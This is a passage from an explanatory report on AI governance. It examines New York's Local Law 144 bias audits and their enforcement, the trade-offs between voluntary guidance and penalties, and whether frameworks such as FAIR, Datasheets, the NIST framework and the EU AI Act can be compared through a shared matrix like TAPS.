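Suppose a New York hospital uses such software to rank applicants for nursing jobs. An independent auditor must have tested the software for bias within the past year. The hospital must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) gives the penalty as USD 500 for a first violation and more for later ones. The maximum for a later violation is USD 1,500, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. A hospital that used an unaudited tool every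 day for a year could in theory owe over USD 500,000.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. As *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains, the impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

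If the software recommends 40% of the men and 30% of the women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the hospital could publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.4, and keep using the software without breaking that law, though it might face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

#### What the audit can miss

Some tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no. For these tools, the rules that Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) examined in *Local Law 144* compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is a perfect 1.0. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the hospital interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview. Filippi and colleagues, who work for a company that sells AI audits, conclude that the measure cannot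 reliably detect bias.

The rules also leave the auditor a lot of discretion. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they don't specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring process around it. The hospital's recruiters might correct the software's bias or make it worse, and an audit of the software alone would not detect either.

An auditor can do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that purely mathematical views of bias are insufficient and proposes audits that also cover governance and risk assessment. The hospital would have to choose such an audit, since the law requires only the ratios.

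#### Who decides whether the law applies

The law's biggest weakness is probably its definition of the tools it covers. A tool counts only if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in an employment decision, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test. The hospital could conclude that its recruiters merely glance at the ranking and so it does not need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit on the hospital's careers page cannot tell whether the hospital is breaking the law, has no such software, or has honestly decided that the law does not apply.

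Employers have published few audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and the required notices from 13. Because employers have so much discretion, the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, and they called this result "null compliance".

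Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fairly unbiased, or employers with worse results may have stopped using their tools or decided that the law did not cover them. The published audits cannot show which, because they come only from employers that chose to publish.

#### How the city enforced the law

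The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and it relied mainly on complaints. That is a poor method here, because a rejected nurse is unlikely to know that software ranked her, especially if the hospital did not send the notice. A New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 found that the department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

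The 17 were potential breaches, and some employers might have had a good defence, but the difference is too large for a few borderline cases to explain. An employer that knew how the department worked could reasonably have expected never to pay a fine, whatever the maximum.

### Arguments for guidance and for penalties

Supporters of guidance can point to its speed. The White House and the six companies went from a signed accord to dated commitments in about two months. New York took more than a year and a half between passing its law and enforcing it, and changed the proposed measure of bias in that time. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try out different methods, pursue aims other than reducing their legal risk, and use one approach in countries with different laws.

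Guidance also covers subjects that legislators have mostly not regulated. Adams and colleagues found that only 27% of countries had a framework on AI's environmental effects, and 83% of those frameworks were non-binding. A team that wanted advice on its model's energy use would find little law to consult, but the TAPS matrix includes a question about it. Similarly, the Paris Call covers the shutdown of models that a company uses only internally, and a law about products on the market might not apply to those models.

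The objection is that a company can drop a voluntary promise as quickly as it made it. Wang and colleagues point out that a company can decline to take part, sign and do nothing, carry out only the easy parts, or act in ways that nobody can verify, all without penalty. They also warn that a public pledge can create the illusion of action. Expensive precautions also put a well-meaning company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't take them. A penalty that applies to everyone reduces that disadvantage.

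Penalties can lead people to do little beyond what an inspector checks. Local Law 144 requires ratios for sex and for race or ethnicity but not age, so the hospital could pass its audit with software that rejects most applicants over 50. A datasheet or a TAPS session might have prompted someone to ask about age. This is a reason to keep guidance alongside the law, but a weak argument against penalties. Nobody has shown that the law made New York employers pay less attention to age, and without it many might not have tested for anything.

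The argument that penalties fail when nobody checks compliance has better support, from the comptroller's audit. But the audit also shows an advantage of binding rules. A law makes a particular authority responsible for enforcement, and another public body can then investigate whether that authority is doing its job. Nobody was responsible for enforcing the 2023 commitments, and academics and journalists checked them on their own initiative.

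The results for pledges (53%) and the law (5%) are not directly comparable, so they do not show that pledges work better than a law. Wang and colleagues scored large AI companies on whether they had published anything relevant, and some of the indicators were easy to meet. The students in New York looked for one specific document from employers that may not have needed it. Neither study measured what the same companies did before the pledges or the law, and neither had a comparison group. The ACM experiment had a comparison group, but nobody in it faced a penalty.

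The index has similar limits. It found credible evidence that 35 governments had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, such as social scoring or biometric surveillance. Six of them are in the European Union, whose AI Act bans some of these practices. The bans began more than a year into the period the index covers, so this doesn't necessarily mean that they failed. Adams and colleagues also warn that more open countries may look worse because researchers can find more evidence there.

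New York could get better evidence fairly cheaply by announcing inspections for a randomly chosen half of its large employers and counting, a year later, how many in each half had published an audit. This would measure the effect of checking when the fine stays the same. To measure the effect of the fine itself, the city would have to exempt some employers from it, which would be much harder to justify to people applying to them for jobs.

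## Whether the frameworks can share a common measure

The frameworks differ in what they cover, who checks compliance and what happens when someone does not comply. The table compares eleven of them, and its middle columns are the four scopes of the TAPS matrix.

| Framework | Unit governed | Actors named | Objects | Processes | Impacts | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
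| FAIR | A dataset | None | Data and metadata | Retrieval and access | None | Anyone with an assessment tool | Nothing, unless a funder or journal requires FAIR data |
| FACT | An analysis | None | Data and results | Steps of the analysis | Unfair, wrong or revealing conclusions | Nobody in particular | Nothing |
| Datasheets | A dataset | Creators, funders, data subjects | The dataset | Collection, cleaning, upkeep | Harm from future uses | Readers | Nothing |
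| Model Cards | A released model | Developers, intended users | The model and its data | Testing | Errors by group, ethical concerns | Readers | Nothing |
| Aletheia 2.0 | An AI project | Business owner, staff, customers, public | Training data and model | Checks while the system runs | Jobs, skills, bias | Whoever signs off the product | Whatever the company decides |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system | Leaders, providers, users, suppliers | Data and AI systems | Plan-Do-Check-Act | Impact assessments | Accredited auditor | Possible loss of the certificate |
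| NIST framework | Risk management, or the AI system in context | Whoever the organisation appoints | AI systems | Govern, Map, Measure, Manage | Who could lose out | The organisation itself | Nothing directly |
| 2023 White House commitments | A company | The 16 signers | Models and their weights | Outside testing, reporting | Research on risks to society | Nobody officially | Nothing |
| GDPR | The handling of personal data | Those who handle the data, and the people it describes | Personal data | Consent, security, record-keeping | Impact assessments | Data protection authorities | Fines of up to 4% of turnover or EUR 20 million |
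| EU AI Act | An AI system and its purpose | Providers, deployers, importers, distributors | AI systems and their data | Risk management, monitoring | Health, safety, fundamental rights | Often the provider, then national authorities | Fines of up to 7% of turnover or EUR 35 million |
| New York's Local Law 144 | A hiring tool | Employers, auditors, candidates | Software that scores or ranks people | Yearly audit, notices | Selection rates by sex and race or ethnicity | Independent auditor, city department | Fines of up to USD 1,500 per violation |

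The objects and processes columns have an entry for every framework, so all eleven can be compared on both. The last column varies most. Seven frameworks set no penalty of their own, three carry fines, and under one an organisation can lose its certificate.

Dhiman finds five expectations that ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act share: governance throughout a system's life, risk management, documentation, human oversight and attention to suppliers. Of these, only documentation extends to all eleven frameworks. FAIR, for example, has no rule on human oversight, and a datasheet does not require anyone to manage risks. A record of where the data came from would be useful under at least eight of the eleven.

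### Kuhn's sense: no shared vocabulary

The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry. Two lengths are commensurable if some unit fits a whole number of times into both. No unit does this for the side and diagonal of a square, because the ratio of their lengths is √2, which can't be written as a ratio of whole numbers. The two lengths can still be compared, since the diagonal is about 1.414 times as long as the side.

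In 1962, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both borrowed the term "incommensurability" to describe successive scientific theories. Kuhn (1983) recalls in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* that both wanted to show that words such as "mass" and "element" often change meaning when the theory changes. Nobody can then define every term of the old theory using only the words of the new one, or the reverse.

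Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, traces how Kuhn narrowed this claim. In 1962 it also covered different standards of good science and the idea that rival scientists work in different "worlds". By 1983 it concerned small groups of terms that define each other. One such term is "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning released. A modern chemist can work out what the word referred to in a particular experiment but cannot fully translate it, because its meaning depends on old senses of "principle" and "element" that have no modern equivalent either. Most other words keep their meaning, so people can still compare the theories. Kuhn complained that readers had missed this, and pointed out that "incommensurable", a term from geometry, had never implied that comparison was impossible.

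Most vocabulary problems among responsibility frameworks are milder than this. "Transparency" means different things in FACT and in the TAPS matrix, but a longer phrase can express either meaning. Sankey likewise argues that a word whose meaning changes between scientific theories can still be translated if a combination of other words can replace it.

The AI Act's term "high-risk" is a harder case because it depends on other legal terms, such as "intended purpose", and on the Act's lists of products and uses. The NIST framework has no equivalent. But the Act defines its terms, so someone who uses the NIST framework can learn them.

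"Authority to control" in the CARE principles is probably the best candidate for incommensurability in Kuhn's sense. FAIR's vocabulary of licences and access protocols has no term for a people's collective right to decide about its data, and Traditional Knowledge Labels express only part of that right. However, Urovi and colleagues made their 2023 claim about Datasheets, Model Cards and Aletheia, none of which has an obvious group of untranslatable terms. They also planned a dictionary of shared concepts, which would make little sense if translation were impossible.

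### Raz and Chang: values without a single scale

Philosophers of value use "incommensurable" differently. In *Introduction*, which opens a 1997 volume on the subject, Chang sets Kuhn's idea aside because the volume is about choices within one culture or way of thinking. Chang calls two things incommensurable if no single scale of units can measure both precisely, and incomparable if they cannot be compared at all. Incommensurable things can still be comparable, since one option can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units.

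In Chang's sense, a datasheet and an Aletheia worksheet are certainly incommensurable, because nobody has a unit for measuring responsibility. But the same is true of almost any two documents about ethics, so this is not much of a criticism of these two.

Joseph Raz uses "incommensurable" in a stronger sense, for two options when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. *Incommensurable Values*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes his example of someone who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be.

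The same argument works for frameworks. Suppose the hospital has time for either a datasheet or an Aletheia worksheet and wants the one that protects patients more, but it cannot say that either is better. Someone then adds a useful question about consent to the datasheet. If the two had been equal, the datasheet would now be better, but the hospital probably still couldn't say that it is.

This does not prove that the hospital cannot compare them. *Incommensurable Values* sets out several other explanations. The hospital may not know enough, or "protects patients" may be too vague to settle which is better. Chang proposes that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. For frameworks, lack of knowledge seems the most likely explanation, because there is little evidence of what any of them achieves.

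Chang also argues that things can be compared only in some respect. Datasheets is better than Aletheia for recording how a team collected its data but worse for planning how to retrain staff, so the question of which is more responsible has no clear answer until someone specifies the respect. People may also change the respect to make a choice easier. In Chang's example, someone who cannot tell whether a Hitchcock thriller or an unusual Bach concert would be more enjoyable chooses by novelty instead. A hospital might similarly pick the shortest framework because it cannot tell which one protects patients best.

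The 2023 claim is therefore trivially true in Chang's sense. It might be true in Raz's sense, though nobody has shown this, and it seems to be false in Kuhn's.

### Which differences a matrix can remove

A matrix can deal with differences in vocabulary by giving each meaning its own label. Differences in what each framework governs, such as an organisation, a model or a dataset, are also manageable. Dhiman is more cautious, and lists the unit governed, legal status and the definition of risk as three differences that "cannot be mapped away". A certificate for an organisation will never be a certificate for a model, but a register can record which dataset trained a model and which hospital uses it. People are then much less likely to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

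Differences of value are harder to compare. The matrix puts the heart-failure team's plan for open, reproducible results in the same column as the risk that an insurer copies the model, but it does not show how much reproducibility is worth. Two reasonable people could read the same cells and disagree about that.

A matrix can show who may impose a penalty, but it cannot give a framework legal force, which only a law or a contract can do.

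### Arguments for a single matrix

The first argument for a shared grid is that it exposes gaps. A team that follows both FAIR and FACT might feel well covered until it saw that the actors column was empty for both. The grid can also lead the team to consider people whom none of its documents mention, such as insurers.

A matrix can also assign duties. Urovi and colleagues sensibly want a whole team to contribute to the answers, but each cell could still have one named owner, which would fix the vague "whole team" answer in their example.

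The third argument is that evidence can be reused. Dhiman illustrates this with software that prioritizes medical scans for a radiologist. The hospital does one risk assessment and links it to ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act. A record showing that the radiologist still makes the decision serves both the Act's rule on human oversight and NIST's concern with how people and AI work together. Nobody has yet measured how much work this saves.

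### Objections to a single matrix

As it stands, the TAPS matrix adds another framework to the hundreds it is meant to organize, and a team that has completed a datasheet must answer several of the same questions again. The matrix would add much less work if it were an index, so that the team could fill a cell with a link to the relevant datasheet answer. Someone would have to update the index as laws change. Dhiman has published a machine-readable version of the taxonomy for this purpose, which should make updates easier, though a person still has to decide what each change in the law means.

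A more serious objection is that the categories contain a view of what responsibility is. Urovi and colleagues define privacy as a person's right and freedom to decide who may see information about them. An Indigenous community's authority over its data is collective, so it does not fit the privacy row well. It would probably go under societal values, where a claim to authority would be grouped with norms and customs. Designers can reply that every classification has this problem and that theirs at least has published definitions. They could also let communities add rows, but each new row makes two completed grids harder to compare, so these replies only partly answer the objection.

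The choice of categories matters because people treat such tools as authoritative. One user of the Data Ethics Canvas told Worth and colleagues that pointing to it shows co-workers that "We're not just making this stuff up". This authority helps someone raising an awkward question, but it may also make an issue missing from the tool look less legitimate.

Critics also fear that filling in cells will replace judgement. Worth and colleagues cite several who argue that ethics tools can reduce contested questions to box-ticking. The heart-failure example gives this some support, because its cells contain contradictions that apparently nobody noticed. But a Canvas user said that without the prompts a team might have considered one or two aspects of an issue and missed the rest. Most interviewees used the Canvas for discussion with colleagues, often in workshops, and thought this discussion crucial.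 The criticism would apply much more to a matrix that one person filled in alone and in a hurry.

The sociological objection is that common scales hide disagreement. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines commensuration as comparing different things by a common metric, and analyses it as a form of power. Whoever chooses the metric influences which differences count. The TAPS matrix is not a metric, because its cells contain text, but it could easily become one if a funder required projects to complete 14 of the 16 cells. A project with an excellent plan for protecting patients but three blank cells would then fail, while one with 16 vague sentences would pass. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), Espeland and Sauder discuss the related problem that rankings have reactive effects, meaning that people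 change their behaviour because someone is ranking them.

The best protection is to keep the text and never calculate a total. Dhiman likewise records three separate verdicts on risk instead of averaging them. But calling something incommensurable has political stakes, which Espeland and Stevens discuss. A company with a weak worksheet might be glad to hear that nobody can compare it with a competitor's.

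Different communities may need different frameworks. Taylor and Purtova (2019), in *What is responsible and sustainable data science?*, argue that people disagree about what makes data science responsible because the field is global and includes companies, universities and governments. They propose analysing data science as a commons, a resource that many people share and must govern together. Patients, hospitals and researchers who share health records might settle on different rules from a bank's customers.

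This is a good argument against requiring one set of answers, but a weaker one against asking a shared set of questions. Taylor and Purtova themselves offer a common framework for analysis, which communities could use to develop their own rules. Urovi and colleagues hope for more, suggesting that data science's own ideas about responsibility could be stable common ground between sectors. They give the example of wearable medical sensors, whose data belongs to the manufacturer rather than the wearer. A shared grid would show who owns the data, but it would not persuade a manufacturer that the wearer should own it.

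### A shared grid for people who disagree

A middle position is that people can use the same grid without agreeing on what responsibility requires. Star and Griesemer described this kind of cooperation in 1989, in a study of a natural history museum in Berkeley. Amateur collectors, trappers, administrators and scientists had different aims but worked with the same specimens, maps and forms. Star and Griesemer called these boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all the groups to recognise as the same thing.

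The Data Ethics Canvas seems to work a little like this. Worth and colleagues describe it as "brokering" between people who approach data from different perspectives, though they do not call it a boundary object. Users called it "agnostic" and "basic", and said it gave them a shared language without specialist terms. One valued the question format because questions do not impose an answer on partners. Another wanted everyone to leave the room agreeing on the main problems and good ways to deal with them.

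Only a couple of users, however, had involved anyone from outside the organisation running the project. The study therefore shows that the Canvas can help colleagues with different jobs, such as engineers and managers, but very little about whether a grid can help a hospital and an insurer, or a company and the people its software rejects. The interviewees' reports of how the tool changed reluctant colleagues were also second-hand.

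Users dropped sections of the Canvas, rewrote questions for their own field and added case studies. These changes made the tool more useful locally, but two organisations that edit it differently can no longer compare their answers. A shared matrix would probably need a small fixed core, with everything else open to change.

Agreement on the problems also did not guarantee action, and neither the Canvas nor the TAPS matrix provides a consequence for doing nothing. Two interviewees had adapted the Canvas into frameworks of their own that did, by making follow-up compulsory. In one organisation, the product manager could check how thoroughly people had thought through the issues. In the other, the team had to act on any concern it identified.

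### An illustration: two more questions for each cell

The TAPS matrix could cover consequences by adding two questions to each of its 16 cells: who can compel an answer, and what happens after a breach? This is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it. It would add 32 questions to the existing 101, though many of the answers would be short.

The matrix already has questions about an organisation's own procedures for breaches and unintended outcomes. In the heart-failure example, the team reports a data leak through the university's IT service desk. The answer does not mention an outside authority, although the GDPR generally requires an organisation to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about a leak that could put people at risk.

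The table applies the two new questions to two cells of the heart-failure project.

| | Privacy of impacts | Societal values of processes |
|---|---|---|
| Published answer | Names may remain in the doctors' notes, so sharing them without a confidentiality agreement could harm privacy | The team will check the model's accuracy separately for men and women |
| Who can compel an answer? | The Dutch data protection authority | The ethics committee, if its approval depends on the check. From 2 August 2028, perhaps also a national authority under the AI Act |
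| What follows a breach? | A fine of up to EUR 20 million or 4% of turnover if the sharing breaks the GDPR's basic principles | Possibly the loss of ethical approval. Later, perhaps a fine of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of turnover |

The first cell contains a legal duty that an authority can enforce now, while the second contains mostly a promise. Whether that promise becomes a legal duty depends on facts the original matrix has no question about, such as whether the model counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, and when the hospital first used it. Even if it does, a public hospital might face no fine.

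For some cells, the answers to the two questions would be "nobody" and "nothing". The cell for the team's list of possible misuses by insurers may be one of them. The hospital's managers would learn from those answers that the work will happen only if they insist on it.

The new questions could also be falsely reassuring, because an authority that can compel an answer may rarely ask for one, as with New York's hiring law. For a realistic picture, a team would have to note how often the authority checks.
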